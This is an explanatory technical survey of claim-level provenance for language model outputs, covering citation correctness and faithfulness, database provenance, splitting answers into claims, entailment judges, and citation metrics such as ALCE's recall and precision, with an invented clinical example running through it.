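# Claim-level provenance and revision tracking in language model outputs

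## What a recorded history of a claim would contain

Claim-level provenance is the recorded history of each claim in a language model's output. A claim is one assertion that a reader can judge true or false by itself, so a single sentence may contain several. The history includes the source the claim rests on, the step that linked the claim to that source, and any later changes to its wording.

The case for keeping such records is mainly that they save labour. A research agent (a model that searches, reads and writes over many steps) can finish a report in minutes. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the laborious part is now tracing, which means working out which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored and where the evidence conflicts. A good record should make tracing easy enough for a person or a program to check the output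 and act on the errors.

In an invented example, a doctor asks a model about a new drug for a relapsing illness, and the model replies: "The trial enrolled 412 patients [1]. The drug cut relapses by 30 percent [2]. It is therefore worth offering to this group." Source 1 is the trial's entry in a public registry, and source 2 is a journal article reporting the results. The bracketed numbers are citations, which are attributions that the reader can see. Attribution means linking a claim to a source by any method. The last sentence has no citation, although it is the one the doctor would act on.

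### Two routes to a sentence

A model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, picks one, appends it and repeats. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) writes the probability of an answer y to a question x under parameters θ as P<sub>θ</sub>(y | x). Parametric memory is whatever the model can state in this way without being given a document. If "412" comes from parametric memory, the model computed it from a vast number of parameters, none of which records the source page. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes such knowledge as implicit in the weights and hard to trace. Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, writes that data absorbed in training are in practice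 "lost to citation".

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, fetches passages first and gives them to the model along with the question. A retriever scores the documents in a collection against the question, the system puts the best few into the prompt, and the model then writes as before. In the classic formulation the probability of an answer becomes a sum over the retrieved documents d:

P(y | x) = Σ<sub>d</sub> P(d | x) · P(y | x, d)

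The first factor is the weight the retriever gives a document, and the second is the probability of the answer given the question and that document. The parameters still determine the second factor. The sum also combines the documents, so a finished answer cannot be divided into one share per source. Many systems combine them further by placing all the passages in one prompt.

A model can answer the same question differently from memory than from retrieved passages. In an experiment in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model asked which team Kaepernick played for answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory, but "Not enough information" when it was given retrieved passages. The prompt had told it to answer only from the passages, and when those were three true but off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. When a model follows such a strict instruction, it is fairly clear whether an answer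 came from memory or from the passages. In other settings, an answer can draw on both. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, note that a model may rely on memory rather than on the passages it cites, and that when it receives ten passages and cites two, the other eight may still have influenced its answer.

Retrieval leaves a log for the answer as a whole. The log lists what went into the prompt but doesn't link "412" to a line of the registry entry. In many systems, a citation doesn't reliably supply that link either, because the model predicts the citation marker the same way it predicts the number and can get either one wrong.

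### Four questions about one claim

"Where did this come from?" runs together several questions that call for different evidence.

Citation correctness means that the cited source supports the claim. Anyone with both texts can judge this without knowing anything about the model. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats support as a relation between the content of a passage and the content of a claim, so a passage can support a claim even if no system ever retrieved it.

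Reading a claim and its source cannot establish whether the model used the source, because that depends on what the model would have written without it. The usual test is ablation, which means removing part of the input, rerunning the model and seeing what changes. A citation is faithful only if the source supports the claim and causally influenced the model's statement of it. If a model produced "30 percent" from memory and attached an article that happens to fit, which is called post-rationalization, the citation would be correct but unfaithful. A doctor who only wants to know whether 30 percent is right may not care, but someone deciding how far to trust the model's next figure has more reason to.

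A revision record shows how a claim has changed. It stores the earlier and later wording, who or what made the change, and why. For example, an earlier draft may have given a different percentage, which a reader could not tell from the final text alone.

A claim's recorded history would include what else depends on it. The recommendation to offer the drug depends on the relapse figure, which depends on the journal article. A dependency map is a graph of such links. If the journal retracts the article, a reader can use the map to find both the figure and the recommendation, whereas a search for citations to the article would miss the recommendation.

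Something can influence a model's output without supporting it. Wang and colleagues describe a tool output that changes an agent's decision without justifying it, and a false item in memory that drives an action but supports nothing. A record with a single "source" field cannot represent either case.

The entries also differ in reliability, and Wang and colleagues sort them by origin. The running software can log some facts directly, such as which passages it supplied to the model. Logs never record support and influence, so a person or program has to infer them afterwards by judgement or experiment. A citation that the model itself produces is a third kind of entry, a declared link, which they rank as the weakest. A system can log revisions if it keeps versions, and otherwise has to reconstruct them by matching old text to new. A usable record would therefore mark each entry as logged, inferred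 or declared.

Recording a claim's history is different from marking a text as AI-generated. A watermark, for instance, is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that lets a detector recognise the model's output. Changing 412 to 142 in the doctor's answer would leave the verdict "written by a machine" as true as before. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang et al., 2025) also separates tracing a text to a model from tracing its content to training data or external documents.

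### Older forms of the idea

Database researchers faced a simpler version of this problem. A query builds a new table from stored ones, and a user who doubts a row in the result wants to know what produced it. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes why-provenance, the source data that influenced the existence of a result, from where-provenance, the location a value came from.

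*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates why-provenance and where-provenance with a travel portal. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query for agencies that offer boat tours returns a row with HarborCruz and its number. The why-provenance of that row is a pair of stored rows, the agency's entry and its boat trip to Monterey, which together suffice to produce it. The where-provenance of the name "HarborCruz" is the cell the query copied it from. A second agency, BayTours, runs two boat trips, so the why-provenance of its row contains two alternative pairs.

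How-provenance also records the structure of the derivation, as a polynomial. Multiplication represents rows that the query combines, and addition represents alternatives, so the BayTours result is a·b + a·c, where a is the agency's row and b and c are the trips. The polynomial also shows when a query uses one row twice, which a list of sufficient rows does not show.

All of this is computable because a query is a short formula with known rules. Nobody can read a language model's computation that way, so answering the same questions about a model takes judgement and experiment. In both cases, though, identical outputs can have different origins, because origin depends on the process that produced them. Cheney and colleagues show that two queries which always return the same rows can differ in where-provenance, because one copies the agency's name from the first table and the other from the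 second. Similarly, two models could print the doctor's answer word for word, one from the registry entry and the other from memory.

The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013) is the common vocabulary for records that pass between systems. It distinguishes entities (things with some fixed aspects), activities (which happen over time and use or generate entities) and agents (which bear responsibility). In the example, the registry entry and the finished sentence are entities, the model's run is an activity, and the model and its operator are agents. A derivation links a new entity to an older one that affected it. A revision is a derivation that produces a revised version of an original, and an invalidation marks when an entity stops being available. The standard also defines "attribution", but uses the word to mean ascribing an entity to an agent, such as a blog post to its author.

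In PROV-DM's example, an artist mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, so the activity used the paint but the painting does not derive from it. The same distinction applies to a passage that is in the prompt but has no effect on the output. PROV-DM deliberately does not specify how to establish that a derivation took place. A larger gap for tracking claims is that none of its relations compares the content of two entities, as Wang and colleagues observe. A complete PROV record of the doctor's answer could therefore list every document the model received without showing whether any of them supports the 30 percent figure.

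*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a test for whether sources support a statement, called "attributable to identified sources". A statement s is attributable to a set of source passages P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The statement must first make sense on its own. In the paper's example, a system replies "he was 25 years old", which nobody can check until it is rewritten as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A paragraph with Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date then passes the test, although the hearer has to subtract one date from the other.

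Rashkin and colleagues deliberately keep the definition narrow. They leave the quality of the source to other measures and do not judge whether the claim is true. If the registry entry is wrong about the 412 patients, the claim is still fully attributable to it. The test also does not show whether the model relied on the passage.

### The ambition

*Design Sketches*, published by the research group Forethought in December 2025, describes what a full system might offer. Anyone who reads a claim in an article, a post or an AI's answer could see its "complete epistemic genealogy": the chain of citations, the original data, the assumptions behind the method and a reliability score for every link. Software would break documents into claims, follow their explicit references, estimate the unstated connections and check for circular citation. A public database would keep versioned assessments of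 commonly cited sources.

Forethought sees no obvious technical blocker, though it expects trouble from the cost of very broad coverage and from errors that accumulate when models check the work of models. It also concedes that such a system is hard to start because it is most useful at scale. It sensibly suggests that readers could treat unsourced AI answers as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to supply sources. Its claim that RAG makes tracing easy is too quick. RAG makes it easy to list the documents the model received, but it still takes work to establish whether those documents support or influenced each claim.

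### The record for the invented answer

An auditor who wanted all four questions answered for the doctor's three sentences would need roughly the following.

| Entry | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone claim | The trial of the drug enrolled 412 patients | In that trial, patients on the drug had 30 percent fewer relapses than the comparison group | The drug is worth offering to patients like those in the trial |
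| Source and place | Registry entry: version, enrolment field | Journal article: version, exact sentence or table cell | None: an inference from sentences 1 and 2 |
| Support | Verdict on the figure, and who or what gave it | Verdict on the figure and on the comparison | Verdict on the inference, with any missing premises |
| Influence | Model's answer without the registry entry | Model's answer without the article | Model's answer without either source |
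| Revisions | Earlier figures, with author and reason | Earlier figures, with author and reason | Earlier and stronger or weaker advice |
| Dependents | Sentence 3 | Sentence 3 | Anything that later repeats the advice |

Each claim also needs a record of how the system produced it. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) lists the model and its version, the prompt, settings such as temperature (which controls the randomness of word choice) and the date, because the same document can yield different results under different settings. It recommends recording the source's version and retraction status separately from the extraction software's version, since either can change without the other. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026), which applies PROV to AI-drafted arguments, adds the person who approved or modified the text.

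Omitting one of these fields limits what a reader can do with the record. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a table of claims that language-model agents extracted from published sources. On their second pass, the agents stored a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that exposes any later alteration) of every source they fetched, but nobody recorded the exact model version. The paper calls the extraction "auditable but not re-executable" because a reader can check the table against the sources but cannot run the same process again.

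*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) argues that the record should be structured metadata that a program can look up, because a model can fabricate a reference in running text. A pointer in the metadata can still be false, but a lookup can expose it. Faizan and Alharthi want records of influence to include the method of measurement and the conditions under which it holds, because numbers from two systems are not comparable without them.

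The third sentence, the recommendation, is the hardest to fit in. Rasheed and colleagues propose a graph with nodes for sources, reasoning steps and claims, and with links that mean "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". In their scheme, no link may start from a claim. Sentence 2 therefore cannot support sentence 3 directly, and the recommendation has to be linked to the article through its own reasoning step. Someone tracing the effects of a retraction of the article would still reach the recommendation by that path, but someone tracing a correction to the wording of sentence 2 would not. They also define two scores: provenance coverage, the share of claims with a complete path back to sources, and provenance soundness, the share of citations whose source entails the claim. The recommendation could count as fully covered because of its reasoning step, and it would not count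 towards soundness because it cites nothing. Yet it is the claim with the most incomplete support, since neither source, as the answer reports them, gives the drug's side effects, its price or the alternatives open to these patients.

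## Splitting an answer into claims and testing their support

A careful reader could check the doctor's three sentences against the registry entry and the article in a few minutes. Nobody can do that for every answer a busy system produces, so programs do it, and most of them follow the same steps. They split the answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, find the passage it cites, and test whether the passage entails the claim. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim.

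### Splitting and rewriting

A sentence is often too large for a yes-or-no verdict. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their method splits a response y into a list A<sub>y</sub> of atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each. It then computes the share that a chosen knowledge source C supports:

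f(y) = (1 / |A<sub>y</sub>|) · Σ<sub>a ∈ A<sub>y</sub></sub> I[C supports a]

The indicator I is 1 if C supports the fact and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answers. Human annotators using Wikipedia as the source gave ChatGPT a score of 58.3 percent. The formula weights every fact equally, so in the doctor's answer the number of patients would count as much as the effect of the drug. It also ignores omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

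Splitting an answer into claims has no natural stopping point. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which can be split into one claim per state, or further into claims like "California exists". They therefore ignore the size of the claims and check whether the original text entails them, whether they cover everything checkable in it, and whether each one keeps the context it needs.

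The paper that introduced Claimify compared four extraction methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot. The better methods rarely distorted the text, which entailed 99 percent of the claims from both VeriScore and Claimify. Omission was a bigger problem, as VeriScore missed about 44 percent of the checkable content and Claimify missed about 12 percent.

Omissions are also hard to notice afterwards. In *GANDR* (2026), a system that audits claims in legal answers, the human annotators labelled the system's own list of claims, so they never saw what the splitter had dropped. Claimify keeps only verifiable content, and Metropolitansky and Larson treat a recommendation about what someone ought to do as unverifiable, so Claimify would probably discard "It is therefore worth offering to this group" from the doctor's answer. The answer would then pass with two out of two claims supported, even though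 its advice was never checked.

The next step is to replace words that depend on context for their meaning. "The drug cut relapses by 30 percent" needs the drug's name and the comparison group, and the advice contains both "it" and "this group". Claimify resolves such references only if readers would probably agree on the meaning from the question and the surrounding text. Otherwise it sets the whole sentence aside, even if part of it is clear. It puts inferred context in square brackets, so a checker can see which words were not in the answer.

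A claim can also look complete but lack context needed to check it. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. Given only the extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker might find Smith opposing regulation in healthcare and call the claim false. In another of their examples, a checker could reach the right verdict from the wrong evidence. The claim "Miller has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence about Stephen Miller's immigration policies, but a page about a building architect called John Miller would confirm it. The provenance record would then link the claim to the wrong person.

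A model that paraphrases a claim may silently correct it, and a statement that was not in the answer would then pass the test. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) avoids this by copying claims word for word, but a copied claim keeps its pronouns. A record could reasonably store both the copied claim and the paraphrase.

These errors seem to matter more for single claims than for averages. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long veterinary answers, reports a manual review of 120 split segments. Eleven had problems, including five slight changes of meaning and two unresolved references. Correcting a faulty split changed the segment's score by 0.07 on average, but the effect over all 120 segments was only 0.006.

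### Testing a claim against a passage

Either an entailment classifier or a general language model can test whether a passage supports a claim. The classifier, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, takes the passage as a premise and the claim as a hypothesis, and outputs whether the premise entails the hypothesis. The language model acts as a judge and receives the claim, the passage and written instructions. Metropolitansky and Larson tried both on 80 extracted claims that they had labeled themselves, checking each claim against the text it came from. The judge disagreed with their labels on 5 claims, and the classifier disagreed on 12 or 32, depending on its configuration.

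A claim has to be tested against the source's own text. Some RAG systems shorten retrieved passages before the model sees them, and a claim can match the shortened text without matching the original, for example if the shortening dropped a "may". *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore scores every citation twice, once against the shortened text and once against spans of the source. The second score is limited because the same classifier selects and judges the spans, and because failing to find a matching span doesn't prove that the source lacks one.

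Some claims need support from two passages. For example, "In a trial of 412 patients, the drug cut relapses by 30 percent" may draw the number of patients from a registry entry and the drop in relapses from an article. A checker that reads one passage at a time would reject the claim or call it partly supported. Joining the passages before the test solves this, though it gives the checker more text to read.

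A number can be copied correctly and still describe the wrong thing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) compares figures in papers written by AI research agents with the agents' own files. Of 53 unsupported figures in the labelled samples, 47 were real values taken from the wrong place. Some papers gave a standard deviation as a mean, or credited the proposed model with a baseline's result. Searching the doctor's article for "30 percent" would likewise find a match even if the figure described hospital admissions. A proper test has to match the quantity, the group and the comparison as well as the number.

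Judges also miss small increases in the strength of a claim. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ForceBench, a test made of 198 pairs of claims. The claims in each pair share a passage, which warrants one claim but not the other, slightly stronger one. In one pair, the passage puts Ebola's reproduction number at about 1.5 to 2.0, and the stronger claim puts it at exactly 2.0. In other pairs, the stronger claim changes "may have been" to "were", extends a trial in children to patients in general, turns an association into a cause, or presents a dated finding as current. A judge fails a pair if it scores the stronger claim at least as high as the weaker one.

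Four judges, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed 47.2 percent of the time when the prompt asked an ordinary question about support. Telling them to consider the strength of the evidence cut this to 24.5 percent, even when the prompt did not list the kinds of exaggeration in the test. Hand-written rules that checked for signs such as a missing "may" failed 23.2 percent of the time. Ties count as failures and the ordinary prompt allowed only three scores, so in many failures the judge may have seen no difference between the claims. The results show a blind spot but give little indication of how often it matters in ordinary use, because the pairs of claims come from passages chosen to expose such differences.

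A more detailed verdict helps an editor repair the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of quotations in clinical answers, calls it "strength inflation" when "may consider" becomes "should", and "scope inflation" when a finding about a subgroup is applied to everyone. A claim that the quotation doesn't address is an "unsupported addition". An editor can fix inflated claims by restoring the source's wording, but must find another source for an unsupported addition or delete it. *SciLens* (2026) also adjusts how strictly it tests a claim according to the claim's qualifier. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim with "all" or "highest", whereas the system judges a claim with "usually" or "slightly" by the main trend in the data.

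### Citation recall and citation precision

To score a whole answer, a checker has to combine its verdicts. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark, which defines two ways to do this. ALCE treats each sentence as a statement s<sub>i</sub> with a set of cited passages C<sub>i</sub>. Its classifier φ outputs 1 if a premise entails a hypothesis and 0 otherwise.

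The **citation recall** of a statement is 1 if and only if it has at least one citation and φ(concat(C<sub>i</sub>), s<sub>i</sub>) = 1, where "concat" joins the cited passages. The answer's recall is the average over its statements.

**Citation precision** applies to each citation c<sub>i,j</sub>. A citation is irrelevant if and only if both of these hold:

- φ(c<sub>i,j</sub>, s<sub>i</sub>) = 0, so the passage alone does not entail the statement;
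- φ(concat(C<sub>i</sub> \ {c<sub>i,j</sub>}), s<sub>i</sub>) = 1, so the remaining passages still entail it.

A citation has precision 1 if its statement has recall 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The answer's precision is the average precision of its citations.

Suppose the registry entry entails the doctor's first sentence and the article entails the second. The third sentence has no citation and scores 0, so recall is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. Both citations support their sentences, so precision is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.

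*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted versions of precision and recall in a public evaluation of RAG systems. Full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. Weighted precision averages these values over the citations, and weighted recall averages them over the sentences. The table compares the two methods on variants of the doctor's answer.

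| Variant | ALCE recall | ALCE precision | Weighted recall | Weighted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both citations fully support their sentences | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| The article supports only part of sentence 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Sentence 3 also cites the article, which does not support it | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Recall is the same in the last variant as in the first, because an openly uncited inference and a false citation both score zero. Only precision differs between the two. Deleting the advice would raise recall to 1.

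ALCE can also penalise a useful citation. Suppose the combined sentence about 412 patients and 30 percent cites both sources, and the article also reports the enrolment figure. The article alone then entails the whole sentence. The registry entry alone does not, and the article still supports the sentence without it, so ALCE counts the entry as irrelevant even though it confirms half the sentence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect partial support and therefore gives lower precision scores than people would. They also found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top retrieved passage and citing it, so ALCE measures fluency and correctness as well.

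### How well judges agree with people

ALCE's classifier matched human annotators on 85.1 percent of recall judgements and 77.6 percent of precision judgements. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision.

Newer judges do well at separating supported claims from the rest. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three of them (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) agreed with one annotator on 80.4 to 90.2 percent of 102 claims. Two people who labelled 49 of the same claims agreed on 87.8 percent, so the better judges agreed with a person about as often as the two people agreed with each other. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports kappas of 0.788 to 0.879 between the small model GPT-4o mini and the majority of three annotators, over five ways of classifying citations.

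Agreement is lower on material designed to mislead. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, planted errors in about 60 percent of the cited claims in a long report and gave eight judges its 624 citations. On factual support, kappa ranged from 0.580 to 0.701. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but the confidence intervals of all eight judges overlapped, and it cost about 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest. Judges with similar scores still differed in whether they tended to accept bad citations or reject good ones, and training a model on their verdicts would pass that bias on. The reference labels came from a panel of six models whose decisions a person reviewed, and two of the eight judges were also on the panel, so the figures partly measure agreement between models.

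Agreement falls further with graded verdicts. The checker in *GANDR* flagged 87.5 percent of the claims that two law-trained annotators questioned, and 80.2 percent of its flags were right. But it matched their exact label, out of four, only 45.8 percent of the time. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o and human judges gave the same grade, out of three, to 56 percent of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. The human judges chose "no support" for 35 percent of the pairs, while GPT-4o chose it for 18 percent.

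The human labels in that study are not fully reliable either. Another person re-examined 537 disagreements from scratch and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original human judge about a third of the time. The human judges had overlooked statements in the middle of passages, and Thakur and colleagues suspect that they sometimes relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o had missed the ends of sentences and confused related terms such as police and security specialists. In a second group of topics, people saw GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72 percent, perhaps partly because they deferred to the model.

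A method that ranks systems correctly can still put many wrong verdicts into a claim-level record, because errors on individual claims can cancel out in an average. Min and colleagues built an automatic version of FActScore that came within two percentage points of the human score when they picked the best variant for each model. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than a weaker judge did, but it mostly erred by labeling unsupported facts as supported, which inflated the score. The weaker judge made mistakes in both directions and came closer to the human score for two of the three models tested.

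### Kinds of support

Even when a "supported" label is correct, it doesn't show how the claim relates to its source. In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) gave four commercial systems a paragraph about an invented company, Acme, containing the phrase "Total revenue reached $847.2 million". They then asked for Acme's revenue in the quarter the paragraph described. One system repeated the figure and another rounded it to "over $847 million". A third reported it as "revenue", which assumes that the user meant total revenue. All of these answers count as supported. If the user asks whether Acme is doing well, the system also has to choose what "well" means, because the document doesn't specify it.

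Sarkar and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a description of how a statement relates to a document. They suggest direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on further assumptions. "The cat sat on the mat" implies that the cat is able to sit, but concluding that an animal sat there also requires the premise that cats are animals. They argue that readers have too little time to audit every claim and should concentrate on those that depend on further assumptions. A verdict that says only "supported" may even discourage readers from checking.

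Sarkar and colleagues concede that almost any inference can be said to need an unstated premise. The last category could therefore absorb most of the others. They want the smallest set of relations that annotators can apply consistently and readers find useful. They outline how to develop and test such a set, but its benefit to readers is still a hypothesis.

A dataset from the previous year gives some idea of how consistently people can apply such labels. Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TROVE*, trace each sentence of a text to particular source sentences and assign each link one of four relations:

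- **Quotation**: the sentence copies all or part of the source.
- **Compression**: it paraphrases or summarises one or more source sentences.
- **Inference**: it follows from the source by reasoning, which includes generalising or making something more specific.
- **Others**: anything else, including negation and contradiction.

One sentence can have several relations to its source text. One example is a summary sentence about a medical team in Gothenburg transferring embryos to four of nine women. It compresses a source sentence about the transfers, but the city is an inference from another sentence, which gives the lead doctor's university.

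GPT-4o made a first pass over candidate sentences from several search methods, and eight graduate students spent about 510 hours correcting the results and adding sources it had missed. On a sample that different annotators labelled separately, agreement on the source sentences (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the language and the number of documents. Agreement on the relation was lower in every group, at 0.49 to 0.62. Trained annotators differed this much with only four labels, so a finer taxonomy will probably produce lower agreement unless its rules are much clearer.

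A record needs a verdict on support as well as a relation label, because the label "others" includes contradiction and a generalisation can claim more than its source supports. With both, the doctor's first two sentences would appear as supported compressions. The third would appear as an inference that assumes the side effects are acceptable and no alternative is better, which is more useful to the doctor than ALCE's score of zero.

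### How much text to cite

Small claims are easier to judge, but dividing the sources just as finely can separate sentences that are needed together as evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* In one of their examples, a model answers a question correctly but cites only a sentence that names Alberic III. The citation fails because the relationship it must support is stated in the neighbouring sentences. When the same sentences form one chunk, a single citation covers them all.

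In their experiment, four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters received complete documents divided into chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, then wrote answers and cited chunks. Citing a larger chunk brings in more text, so the comparison covers only statements that cited a similar total number of sentences. Citations were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with definitions slightly different from ALCE's. Scores were usually highest with chunks of four to eight sentences. For statements citing 8 to 15 sentences in total, Llama-70B scored 0.372 with single-sentence chunks and 0.667 with eight-sentence chunks. Choosing the best chunk size for citations changed answer correctness by −2.3 to +4.4 percent.

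The size of the penalty is less certain than its direction. Precision in this study counts a chunk as correct if any part of it is relevant, which favours large chunks, as *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* acknowledges. For the largest model, precision rose from 0.31 to 0.85 as chunks grew from 2 to 16 sentences. Recall is better evidence because it measures whether all the cited text together supports the statement, and it peaked at eight sentences before falling. The models also wrote new answers for each chunk size, so the statements differed, and the confidence intervals around Llama-70B's two scores overlap.

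The best size also varied with the task. For Llama-70B, in statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, the best size was 4 sentences for questions that combine facts from several documents and 16 for summaries of government reports.

A record can pair small claims with larger passages. The sentence with the figure in the doctor's article might read "It fell by 30 percent in the treated group", where "it" is the relapse rate named in the previous sentence. The checker would need the whole paragraph to test the claim, but the display could highlight only the sentence with the figure for the doctor.

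## How citations get attached to generated text

The point at which a system selects a source limits what a citation can show about where a claim came from. Some systems look for a source after the model has answered, others put sources in the prompt, and a few choose the exact source text before the model writes a sentence.

### Answering first and searching afterwards

In the simplest arrangement, a model answers from memory, and a program then searches a collection of documents for a passage that supports each claim and attaches a citation. If the passage entails the claim, the citation proves that the claim is supported, but it cannot prove that the model used the passage, which was not in the prompt when the model wrote the sentence. The method is therefore post-rationalization by design. A search for support may also miss contrary evidence, such as a second trial that found no benefit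 from a treatment.

Other after-the-fact methods start from text that the model did receive. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a search for a small set of sentences from that text that still produces the same answer. The program removes one sentence, reruns the model on the rest, and restores the sentence if the new answer is not equivalent to the original. It works from the last sentence to the first so that successive prompts share as much of their opening text as possible, and it repeats the pass until the set stops changing.

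The model can reproduce the answer from the remaining sentences, but not if any one of them is removed. Other sets of sentences may also meet these conditions. If two sentences both give the enrolment as 412, the program removes the later one and keeps the earlier one, whichever the model originally used. A model that learned the figure in training could repeat it without any of the sentences, and the program would then remove them all.

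### Writing with citations inline

Developers of RAG systems can prompt the model to cite its sources. In the format used by the ALCE benchmark, the prompt contains numbered passages, and the model adds the relevant numbers in square brackets after each sentence. A valid number shows that the model received the passage, but not that the passage supports the sentence or influenced it, because the model writes the sentence before the number.

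OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* explains how developers can get a model to cite documents they supply. The developer gives each citable unit a stable identifier, and the model writes that identifier inside a special marker, optionally with a range of lines. A unit can be a whole document, a block of text or a range of lines. OpenAI recommends blocks in most cases, because citing whole documents is imprecise and line ranges are harder for the model. It also recommends markers similar to those its models saw in training, since unfamiliar formats cause more errors.

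The model can still get the identifier wrong. OpenAI's suggested prompt tells it never to invent identifiers or line ranges, but the sample code for extracting citations checks only that an identifier contains permitted characters. A citation to "file99" would pass even if the developer had supplied two files, so the developer has to look up every identifier before displaying it.

A valid citation to a whole document can leave the reader with a lot of text to check. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin et al., 2025) measured how much text ALCE-style citations attach to a single fact. Excluding common words such as "the", the average was 979 words for summaries of several news articles and 2,346 words for long answers to questions. The summaries had no citation for 5.2 percent of their facts, and the long answers had none for 13.8 percent.

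### Selecting the source before writing

Hirsch and colleagues also tested "attribute first, then generate", which Slobodkin and colleagues proposed in 2024. Given the same documents and question, the model first marks the source spans worth using, then writes the answer from them. Each sentence comes with the spans it is based on.

Of the methods so far, this one gives the best evidence, judging by the order of steps alone, that the model used the source. It records the text the model selected before writing the sentence, rather than a source named afterwards, as in an inline citation. The model may still misread the span or add something from memory, so the span must be checked for whether it supports the sentence, as with any other citation.

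The cited text was short, at 33 words per fact for summaries and 43 for long answers. It supported 80.3 percent of the facts in summaries and 88.0 percent in long answers, according to an automatic entailment test. When the facts were rewritten to stand alone, those figures fell to 58.0 and 83.9 percent. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the selected spans leave out context that the rewritten facts need. The method also makes prompts about 90 percent longer than in ordinary generation.

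### Tracing words that the reader picks

LAQuer (localized attribution queries) lets a reader highlight any words in a finished answer and returns the source text for them. A doctor who doubts only the figure "30 percent" in a sentence can get the source for that figure alone. LAQuer takes as input the documents, the answer, the highlighted words and any citations the answer already has.

When a reader highlights part of an answer, a model first rewrites the highlighted words as a standalone statement. For example, if the reader highlights "They deserve to know what they are eating" in an answer about labelling genetically modified food, the model changes "They" to "consumers". The system can then find the source spans by prompting a model to copy out the supporting words, or by matching answer words to source words with similar hidden states, which are the vectors the model computes for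 each fragment of text.

A prompted model can misquote, so a program searches the documents for the copied words, allowing for small differences. If it finds no match after five more attempts, it returns the answer's original citation or, failing that, all the documents. The reader therefore always sees real source text, but it may be the wrong text.

For answers without citations, prompting cut the text to read per fact from 1,682 words to 32 for summaries and from 4,637 to 38 for long answers. The share of standalone facts that the text supported fell from 84.5 to 49.7 percent for summaries, but only from 71.0 to 65.4 percent for long answers. Matching hidden states scored only 13.1 percent for summaries and 18.0 for long answers. When Hirsch and colleagues checked a small sample by hand, prompting scored 39.0 percent for summaries and 59.5 for long answers. In one failure, the system found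 the source for the "issues" in a judge's confirmation hearing but not for the words "Supreme Court".

LAQuer is thus good for finding where to start reading, but not for settling whether a claim has support. The experiment also had no real readers to highlight text, so GPT-4o split the answers into facts and a word-matching program turned each fact back into a highlight.

The likely saving over sentence-level citation is also smaller than the 54 percent Hirsch and colleagues state. In data with human-marked spans, one fact needs 128 characters of source text on average and a whole sentence needs 231, a saving of 45 percent. Their figure compares 128 with 278.5, the length when a single fact cites full source sentences.

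### Training a model to name the sentence and the relation

A prompt can set the format of a citation, and training can also change which sources a model picks. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add provenance triples after each sentence of its answer. Each triple contains a document number, a sentence number and a relation (quotation, compression or inference). The relation labels come from TROVE, but Wei and colleagues dropped its fourth label, "others", as too rare and too vague to train on. Their model therefore cannot mark a source as contradicting the sentence.

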